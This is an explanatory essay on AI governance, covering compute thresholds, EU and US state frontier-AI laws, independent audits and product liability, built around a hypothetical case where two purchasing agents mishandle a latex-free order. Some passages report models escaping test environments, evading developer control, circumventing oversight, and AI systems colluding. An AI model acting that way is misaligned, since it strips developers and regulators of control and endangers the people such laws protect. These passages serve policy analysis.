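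In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping those commitments, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers wanted Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. The definition matters because Google had released the model to the public as a "preview" and held the fuller report until general availability. Google has since published a separate safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. California and the EU have made some of the industry's voluntary promises about publication legally binding.

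Google had benchmark results ready for buyers on launch day, but people interested in safety waited three weeks for a six-page model card. The delay suggests that Google put buyers' needs first, though it doesn't prove that Google skipped any tests.

The critics also focused on individual models. The lawmakers asked for safety reports on a set timeline for all future model releases, and for the names of the outside testers. Google's plan was broader in one respect, since it included a report on each model family and regular reports on dangerous capabilities. But a company that is already late with a short report on one model has a weak case for more flexibility. Per-model reports help hold such companies to account, even when they are a poor guide to the total risk.

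### What it would cost to test models together

Testing combinations of models is unattractive to a company with a launch date because the number of tests grows quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a new model and ten models from other companies are already on the market. Testing the new model alone takes one set of tests. Testing it with each of the ten takes another ten sets, and testing it with each pair takes 45 more, because there are 45 ways to choose two models from ten.

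These results also go out of date. If one competitor replaces its model, Alder has to redo the test with that model and the nine tests that paired it with another. If four competitors do so, well over half of the results are out of date.

| What Alder tests | Sets of tests | Stale after one rival's update | Stale after four rivals' updates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New model alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| With each of ten other models | 10 | 1 | 4 |
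| With each pair of the ten | 45 | 9 | 30 |
| Total | 56 | 10 | 34 |

If each set takes one team a week, the whole programme would take one team more than a year, or ten teams about six weeks. This estimate doesn't include the models' settings. Neon has four effort levels, which control how much work it puts into a task. If Alder's model and the other ten each had four levels, every pairing would have 16 versions, and the ten sets in the second row would become 160.

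The time needed to build a test matters as well as the time needed to run it. Suppose a test takes 20 staff-days to build and one to run. If Alder uses it at ten launches, it takes an average of three staff-days per launch. If Alder builds a test around one combination of rivals' models and it is out of date before the next launch, that single use takes 21 staff-days. A manager with a fixed budget will prefer tests that work at every launch, and the easiest ones to reuse are those that need only the new model.

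OpenAI's system cards show this kind of reuse and its limits. The company tested one model after another with a standard set of requests for forbidden content, until its recent models refused almost all of them. In the card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that the set was no longer useful for detecting small changes. With GPT-5.1, it reported adding two kinds of tests to its baseline, one for users showing signs of psychosis or mania and one for unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. For the GPT-Live voice models, it reused existing infrastructure but also built new tests around how people use voice. OpenAI will therefore build new tests when it sees a new problem, and it can then reuse them for later launches.

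A company could do the same for interactions. Alder could build ten stand-in agents, including a supplier that exaggerates shortages and a customer that panics, and run every new model against them. This would add at most ten sets of tests per launch. Competitors' updates wouldn't make the results out of date, although the stand-ins would gradually become less like the agents people use. Cost is a good explanation for why companies don't test every combination, but not for why a company would test none.

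### Whether competition decides the unit

Competition clearly gives companies a reason to test faster and less thoroughly. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and best had grown and that safety standards were falling across the industry. It is less clear whether competition makes companies test models separately.

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 in 2023 but still assessed and reported on a single model. This suggests that more testing time alone doesn't lead developers to assess models together. However, GPT-4 had few capable agents to interact with in 2023, which weakens this evidence.

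The pauses of 2026 are a better test, because by then agents were common and OpenAI had seen its own models get out of their test environments. The isolation and monitoring it introduced went well beyond checking one model before release, but covered only what OpenAI controls. That fits the accountability explanation, although the company was also responding to an incident that had shown where some of the danger lay.

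OpenAI has also proposed a way to reduce the competitive pressure. *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, credits competition with driving progress and giving people choice. But a company that holds back alone can fall behind, according to the summary of the argument in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI therefore wants shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model, and one measure of progress would be how well a model predicts text. If every company agreed, each could slow down with less fear of its rivals, but they would still be checking models one at a time.

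Competition affects what developers assess by influencing what they sell. OpenAI published a system card for its research tool, Deep Research, though weeks after the launch, and added an appendix on dots when it launched those agents. As developers sell more complete agents, they will probably assess more complete systems. This won't automatically lead anyone to assess negotiations between Birch's agent and Cedar's, because no company launches those negotiations as a product.

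Testing such encounters before a launch could also mean giving a competitor access to an unreleased model. Competition makes this awkward but not impossible. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that the three companies were working together to address safety problems.

### What buyers could ask for

Customers could push developers towards assessing whole deployments, because customers suffer when a deployment fails. Buyers of coding tools already have performance figures for combinations of model and software. On Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, Neon scored 59 in Google's Antigravity tool, at an average cost of $6.86 per task, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 58 in Claude Code, at $15.47 per task. It would make sense to test the same combinations for safety.

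Birch has a stronger reason to ask, because it would have to pay for the warehouse full of gloves. It could require its suppliers to show how the purchasing agent behaves with Birch's own stock rules, payment tools and likely counterparties. An insurer covering Birch's losses would have reason to want the same evidence. But an insurer with a hundred clients using Alder's model would also want good tests of the model itself, because one bad update could lead to a hundred claims at once. Commercial contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't easily tell how often buyers or insurers make such demands.

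Governments can also consider who uses a model. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reported that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customer-by-customer approval of access, because of security concerns. This approach assumes that the danger depends partly on the customer, though it doesn't test what customers build with the model. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework for legal compliance also requires the company to revise its report on a model if new integrations increase the risk.

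Even a careful buyer would pay for tests mainly to prevent its own losses. Birch might commission tests to check whether its agent overpays for gloves, but not care much if the agent's large orders left other hospitals without gloves.

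## Compute thresholds and the legal definition of a covered model

Birch has little reason to pay for tests that protect other hospitals, but a legislature can require such tests on everyone's behalf. It first has to define what the law covers. The main laws on advanced AI do this with a compute threshold. They apply to a model if training it took more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

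### Why legislators chose training compute

Ideally a legislature would regulate only the dangerous models. But nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training it, and experts disagree about how to measure it afterwards. Training computation is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate it while planning a training run. Because computation is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out small firms.

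SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, reflects these considerations. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the legislature wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". By January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also consider the thresholds in other laws and the views of companies, academics and others. None of these factors concerns how well the threshold identifies dangerous models, although the recommendations must also reflect the scientific literature.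 This fits the accountability explanation, at least for the legislators' choice of unit, because they wanted a definition that officials could apply.

Compute has also been treated as a rough sign of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that most supporters of SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that also set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, saw the threshold as a proxy that would catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often use proxies, but they point out that no research had shown models above this threshold to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe.

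Compute is also much easier for a developer to estimate than for an outsider to verify. When Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025, the public did not know whether any of OpenAI's leading reasoning models had crossed the compute threshold.

### Counting the operations

A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

C = 6ND

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. The training process then takes about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the weights.

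Suppose Alder trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Then

C = 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵.

The model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Alder would need more than five times as much computation to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. Alder can calculate this before it starts training, and can also see that using only 8 trillion tokens would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may design their training to stay below a threshold in this way.

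Suppose Alder runs a thousand copies of the model in its research department. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, or 4 × 10¹¹ in this case. After processing 45 trillion tokens in total, the copies would have used as much computation as the training run. The legal count would still be 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, because it includes only training.

The count could change if Alder trained a model on text that the copies had written. The recitals of the EU AI Act include the computation used to generate synthetic training data. SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected jurisdictions to answer such questions differently, so that one law might cover a model that a similar law doesn't. They also asked whether a developer should count computation twice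 when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point, and what "training" would mean for a model that keeps learning while people use it.

Combinations of different models are a bigger problem. Suppose three models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, work together as one agent. Their training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which would put a single model well above the EU's threshold. But each of the three is below it, and neither the EU nor California adds their training operations together. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The danger depends on how well the small models work together, which their training totals don't measure.

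### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such as its abilities, access to tools and number of users. The Commission could therefore apply these rules to the three cooperating models, but it would have to designate each one.

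The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, with effects that can spread widely. The term is a little misleading because "systemic" in finance usually refers to trouble that spreads from one institution to another, while the Act's definition starts from what a model can do.

A provider must evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission enforce them with fines from August 2026.

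The Commission's guidelines, published in July 2025, give a rule of thumb for when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model. It does so if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Alder's model, a third is 6 × 10²⁴ operations. If Birch fine-tuned the model with 10²² operations, one six-hundredth of that amount, it would not become a provider, even if the fine-tuning removed Alder's safeguards. This spares Birch from duties it probably couldn't carry out, but the amount of computation is a poor guide to how much a modification changes the risk.

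Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter writes one framework for the whole company and a separate report on each covered model. In each report, the company describes the model, documents its tests and safeguards, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It sends the report to the EU's AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The company can cover several models in one report if it couldn't explain the assessment of one without the others.

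The Code's appendix on sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems, miscoordinate with them, or come into conflict with them. Signatories are supposed to consider these sources when identifying a model's risks. This goes further than the American laws. Under the Code, a regulator could reasonably ask Alder what it had done about agents like Cedar's.

But interactions are not one of the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess, which are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Code also doesn't require a test in which a model deals with another company's agent. A signatory could consider the risk from interactions, decide that it was small, and say so in a report on one model. The appendix treats collusion and conflict as tendencies of a model, but in the gloves case neither agent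 had a bad tendency by itself.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026). New York's governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendments brought the law much closer to California's. Illinois's governor signed a third law with the same pattern on 6 July (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

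All three states use the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but they reserve the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York originally used the cost of computation to decide which developers were covered. The amendment replaced this with the revenue test, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. A startup that trained a frontier model would still have to report critical safety incidents and publish some basic facts when it released the model, such as its intended uses, but it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework or summarise its risk assessments.

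The laws therefore identify a developer by its model, but many of the duties that follow attach to something else.

| Duty | Where | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model and reduce its systemic risks | EU | Model |
| Model report to the AI Office | EU, under the Code | Model |
| Public report when a model is released | California, New York, Illinois | Model |
| Safety framework | EU, under the Code; California, New York; Illinois from 2028 | Company |
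| Summaries of risk assessments of internal use | California, New York | Internal use |
| Reports of serious incidents | EU, California, New York, Illinois | Model, with internal incidents included in California and New York |
| Registration or disclosure of ownership | New York, Illinois | Company |
| Annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Company |

The rules on internal use are the most relevant to Alder's thousand copies. In California, a large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets almost identical rules, but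 the state must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Both states keep the summaries confidential.

A state government has been asking large developers about internal use since January 2026. Neither law requires a company to test its models in groups, but Alder could hardly manage the risks of a thousand cooperating copies without considering what they do together. If companies assess whatever outsiders can hold them accountable for, these rules should lead to more group testing. Outsiders will struggle to find out whether this has happened, because the evidence is in the confidential summaries.

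The definition of catastrophic risk is narrower. California and New York define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The bad bargain between Birch's agent and Cedar's wouldn't count, however much money it wasted, because neither agent did any of these things. A series of smaller losses across many hospitals wouldn't count either, because the losses wouldn't come from a single incident. New York's law also excludes falls in share value from property damage, so if trading agents from several companies together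 caused a stock market crash, the lost value wouldn't count towards the $1 billion.

Both laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" only if the model did not materially contribute to it. They would still cover a frontier model that worked with another company's agent to attack a power grid. But the laws wouldn't apply if the three models trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations each carried out the attack, because none of them is a frontier model.

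There is no equivalent federal law. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for reporting to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Taiwanese news article *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026) reported that, as of 4 November, the US still had no federal law setting general rules for private AI systems. Members of Congress introduced a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would combine model cards with risk-management frameworks and independent audits, and vary the duties by developer size. Its definition of "deploy" closely follows the state laws (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in mid-September, in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee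 this Summer*, that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor.

### How companies and legislators influenced each other

The legislatures knew that companies were already assessing models individually. California and New York both stated in their findings that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry best practice. They objected that some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient. Both laws allow a developer to put the required information about a model in that model's system card.

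The laws can't explain why companies originally chose the model as the unit of safety assessment, unless companies chose it because they expected regulation. The laws are also weak evidence that the model is the right unit, because legislators may have copied it from the companies rather than independently judging where the danger lies.

Since then, the law has also influenced developers. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets its obligations in California and the EU. The document covers "frontier models" as SB 53 defines them and models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, so the company has one set of models it must assess by law and another it has chosen to assess, though the two probably overlap a great deal.

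The law also affected parts of the newer document beyond its list of models. The document's threshold for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is close to the threshold in California's SB 53 and far lower than the Preparedness Framework's. It also covers some internal use, specifically for "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms", which is nearly SB 53's wording. It makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in California and identifies OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider in the EU, where that company's board oversees systemic risk.

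Manipulation is perhaps the clearest example. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, but the legal framework covers it again because the EU's Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory" and argues that monitoring a system after release may deal with many of these risks better than testing a model beforehand. The legal requirement didn't give the company a good test for manipulation.

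In biology, the new document mostly repeats the old thresholds. Its second and third tiers are very close to High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. The risk explanation predicts this reuse, but the reuse is only weak support for it because the laws hadn't required OpenAI to assess anything other than a model.

The EU's Code names collusion and conflict between AI systems in an appendix as possible sources of risk, but OpenAI's framework has no category for either and doesn't discuss them. OpenAI may cover them in its reports to the AI Office. Still, this mention seems to have affected the framework much less than the Code's list of four compulsory risks. Companies may respond more to what a regulator can easily check than to everything else it mentions.

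OpenAI also commits to deciding every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It doesn't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. For models under the EU Act, it may also revise a report after new integrations, but its example is integration into "OpenAI's systems". Its examples don't include a change in Birch's systems, though they could cover a serious incident at Birch.

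### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan think laws should apply to large AI developers as companies rather than to individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general AI. Companies' budgets change more slowly than training methods, so legislators would have to update the rule less often, and a high spending threshold would still leave out startups.

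Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that compute is becoming a worse proxy for what a model can do, partly because developers have found other ways to improve models, including having them reason for longer before answering. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding, but was almost certainly too small for SB 1047 to cover. They also object to defining covered models by their dangerous abilities instead, because this would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities, since finding one would bring the company under the law.

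They also argue that some risks don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice that an employee was sabotaging its security. In another example, a company has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model with some of that knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment, but together they could be dangerous. Alder's thousand copies are a simpler version of the same problem, and a rule that covered Alder's activities as a whole could deal with both.

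Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal would also reduce arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers fine-tune existing models, combine them and change their scaffolds, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define which of these changes produce one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in any of their models or systems, with extra reports on major decisions in between. Anthropic's Risk Reports, introduced about seven months later, are broadly similar.

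The state laws are a partial version of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a hybrid in which a law covers a company because it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, but then regulates the company's risky activities more generally. They consider this a sensible intermediate step, although it keeps the problems of counting compute. SB 53 is a hybrid of this kind, combining a compute threshold and a revenue test with duties on security, governance and internal use.

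Companies might try to escape a spending rule by splitting their research among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this trick in other industries, and that it would be obvious in an industry with so few leading companies. California's revenue test already includes affiliates' revenue.

A more serious limitation is that a rule about companies still deals with one company at a time. Suppose the three cooperating models, each trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, all belonged to one developer that spent $1.2 billion a year. The spending rule would cover that developer, and a regulator could ask how the models worked together. If the models belonged to three developers that each spent $400 million, the rule would cover none of them. Even if every developer spent enough to be covered, each would answer only for its own activities, and somebody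 would still have to examine how the agents of Birch and Cedar behave towards each other.

### Independent audits

A company-wide rule needs some way to check what the company reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes giving outside experts secure access to confidential information so they can verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. It sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. Public reports aren't enough, because some of the evidence is legitimately secret. An auditor with enough access could examine Alder's thousand copies at work, which nobody could do by reading a system card.

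From 2028, Illinois will require an independent audit of each large developer every year, with rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require no audits. Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard in place of its own, but only if that standard includes audits that are at least as rigorous.

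One objection is that audits can become a formality. The NYU center points out that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. If Alder promised only to test each model separately and kept that promise, it could pass every year without anyone checking how its models behave together. A cautious company that promised more would have more ways to fail. The California and New York laws have a similar weakness, because they require a framework to describe how the company handles each topic but set no minimum level of safety.

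The defence of these laws is that legislators don't yet know what minimum standard to set. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with mandatory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Auditing a company against its own promises is also better than not auditing it, since New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. But such audits work only if the promises are worth checking. The proposal by Brundage and colleagues is stronger on this point because auditors would also use outside standards.

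Audits could also favour established companies. If a thorough audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company that had just crossed the $500 million line, but only 0.05% for one with $10 billion. The line protects smaller companies from this cost until they grow past it. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 listed Anthropic among the bill's supporters, while two industry groups opposed it and three others wanted amendments before they would support it or drop their opposition. A large developer's support doesn't by itself show whether it backs regulation because it takes the risk seriously or because it can afford the costs.

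Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are the hardest case for company-wide rules. An auditor can check how a developer tested a model before publishing it, but not how thousands of strangers will modify and combine it. They will usually spend or earn too little to meet a spending or revenue test, and will rarely use enough computation to become providers under the EU's guidelines. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that rules for leading companies may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and write that they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in the defence of critical infrastructure, which would help no matter which model an attacker used.

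## Liability for harm and the search for a defendant

Unlike compute thresholds and audits, liability applies after someone has been hurt and asks a court to make a company pay. It can still affect what companies test, because the prospect of paying for accidents gives them a reason to look for the causes. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, relies on this argument when it predicts that companies that could face claims over careless design, testing or deployment will invest in testing and monitoring. If so, what they test should depend on what a claimant would have to prove.

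### What a claimant has to prove

In a *negligence* claim, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused damage of a kind the law compensates. In a *product liability* claim, the claimant usually has to show only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the defendant was careless.

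The duty requirement already favours suing whoever controls the product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot app, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) applied the state's rule that a company owes a duty if its activity creates a foreseeable risk to others. The company must also be "in a position to control the risk". Alder can control the risk from its model, and Birch can control the risk from its purchasing agent, but neither controls Cedar's agent.

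The claimant then has to identify something one company did wrong or a defect in one product. Showing that two products are dangerous together isn't enough, because nobody made or sold the pair. The claimant must also show that the fault or defect caused the harm, and each additional company involved gives the defendants another explanation to offer. The type of damage matters too. Courts routinely compensate bodily injury, but many liability rules exclude purely financial losses.

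A claimant's lawyer will look for one product with a demonstrable fault, made by a company that can pay. Companies that anticipate this have a good reason to test their own products but not other companies'. This supports the accountability explanation, but it doesn't explain why developers test models in particular, since the product in a lawsuit may be something larger than a model.

### What courts have treated as the product

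Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to characters in the Character.AI app, died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge allowed nearly all of her claims to proceed. Courts assume at this stage that the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the order shows what the law might allow but does not establish what happened.

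The defendants argued that product liability didn't apply because Character.AI was a service. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims came from its design and not from ideas expressed in it. The alleged design faults included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. Google could be liable as the manufacturer of a component, the language model, because Garcia alleged that the model began at Google and that Google contributed technology and the computing services needed to run it. Google told a Law360 reporter that it had made neither the app nor any part of it, according to *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

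In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks product liability should cover only physical goods. He also thinks an app's design can't be separated from its content, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He worries more that any developer whose model ends up in someone else's chatbot could be liable without having been careless. Developers might then stop letting other companies build on their models. The order is narrower than he fears in one respect, because the judge relied on Google's alleged close involvement and wrote that merely making similar technology public would not have been enough. But a developer that supplied a model that was itself defective could be liable without such involvement.

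The question remains open in the United States. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing, among other things, that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

A British Columbia tribunal decided a case about a much smaller loss without needing to know which AI model was involved. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. As the California committee recounts, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 because it was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page.

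In both cases, the claim concerned what a company offered to the public. If fear of such claims determined what developers assess, they would mostly test finished products, including age checks, filters and instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic do test some of these safeguards, but they deliberately run many tests without them. Liability better explains this practice at a company like Alder, which sells access to its model, because the model is then the product. Model cards and safety frameworks existed before the 2025 order, so they can't be a response to it, although ordinary negligence law already applied.

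### California's rule against blaming the AI

Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. California has barred this defense since January 2026. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which the bill AB 316 created, anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI cannot defend a claim by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) describes the rule as a simple guardrail that will hold up as the technology changes.

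AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming their own AI, probably changes little in practice. The committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully, and claimants must still prove every part of their case. Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that another party was at fault. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that senators amended the bill that September to clarify which defences and evidence remained available. The final version lets defendants dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that someone else, such as another company, was at fault.

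### The European rules from 9 December 2026

The EU has gone further by treating software as a product in its revised Product Liability Directive. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The introductory recitals in *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), the text from just before adoption, add that software includes AI systems and software that people use over a network. OpenAI's argument in Florida would therefore be difficult to make in Europe.

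The definition of a manufacturer includes a company that sells a product under its own name and one that develops a product for its own use. Birch could therefore be the manufacturer of its purchasing agent even though it has never sold the agent. A component can be anything that a company integrates into a product or connects to it. If the component was defective and the product's manufacturer made or approved the connection, the manufacturers of the product and the component can both be liable. The injured person can recover the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover money from the other.

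Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but European Union law makes this easier. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

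These rules don't help with the warehouse full of gloves, because only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and purely financial losses don't qualify. In *Agents IA* (2026), ActuIA contrasts this with JPMorgan Chase's warning on 13 October that customers who give an AI agent their banking credentials will have to bear any resulting losses. A customer or company that loses money may still have a claim under a contract or national law. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member considers the AI Act sufficient. One of the Socialists, Brando Benifei, spoke with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*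 about the gaps left by the withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from developer to user.

The directive may also fail to cover harm caused during internal testing. A manufacturer can avoid liability under the directive by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose unreleased model broke out of a test and harmed someone might be able to prove both. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, wants new legislation that would cover testing and development.

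### An injury at a handoff

Suppose a patient at one of Birch's hospitals has a severe latex allergy. The hospital needs latex-free gloves, so Birch's agent compares several suppliers and chooses Cedar. No employee makes that choice. Birch's agent sends Cedar's agent an item code for gloves and writes "latex-free only" in the notes field. Cedar's agent treats notes as delivery instructions, so it sends ordinary latex gloves. Nobody at the hospital reads the box, and the patient nearly dies.

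Birch had tested its agent and found that it always stated medical requirements. Cedar had tested its own agent and found that it always met the requirements in its order form. Alder had found nothing wrong with the model behind Birch's agent. Every test result was correct, but no one had tested whether a requirement would get from one agent to the other.

The patient has suffered a bodily injury, so the type of damage is no obstacle to a claim. The hospital is an obvious defendant because it owes its patients a duty of care however it buys its gloves. It is harder to say whether Alder or Cedar would also have to pay, and whether any of the three had a good enough reason to look for the fault beforehand.

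In a June 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's blog, Srinivasan argues that three established legal doctrines are a poor fit for such cases because the doctrines assume people decided which products would work together. In the example, Birch's agent decided this while it was working.

The *component parts doctrine* determines when the manufacturer of a part must pay for harm caused by the finished product. In Florida, the manufacturer can be liable if the part was defective and caused the harm, or if the manufacturer substantially participated in integrating the part into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. Srinivasan objects that this doctrine was designed for fixed parts that an assembler selected in advance. If Birch's agent selects Cedar's agent mid-task, a court would have to decide whether Birch had assembled a product from both.

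Under the EU's rules, the answer may depend on whether the manufacturer consented to the connection. Making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands doesn't by itself count as consent. Birch could argue that it had never approved Cedar's agent. The patient could reply that Birch had told its own agent to find suppliers, and so had approved whichever one the agent chose. The directive doesn't settle this, so Srinivasan's objection has some force here.

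Both sets of rules also make it risky for a company to get involved in another company's product. A developer that helps a customer integrate its model might meet Florida's test of substantial participation, and a European company that formally approves a partner's agent may become liable for that agent's defects. Joint testing usually requires this kind of cooperation. But the risk shouldn't be overstated, since the judge in *Garcia* cited an earlier case in which the court didn't find substantial participation even though a company had designed car seats with the carmaker.

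The second doctrine, *respondeat superior*, makes employers liable for what their employees do at work. Srinivasan argues that it requires someone who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that this chain of authority breaks when one company's agent delegates to another's. This description is too strict, because employers are often liable for careless acts they never authorised, as long as the employee was doing the job. A court could also hold a company liable more directly by treating its agent as a tool, much as the Canadian tribunal treated Air Canada's chatbot. But neither approach would make Birch responsible for Cedar's agent, because that agent works for Cedar.

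Srinivasan also argues that AB 316 doesn't specify which of several companies loses the right to blame the AI. But the wording suggests they all do, because the law applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used the AI. The law's real limitation is that it doesn't help a court decide how much each company should pay.

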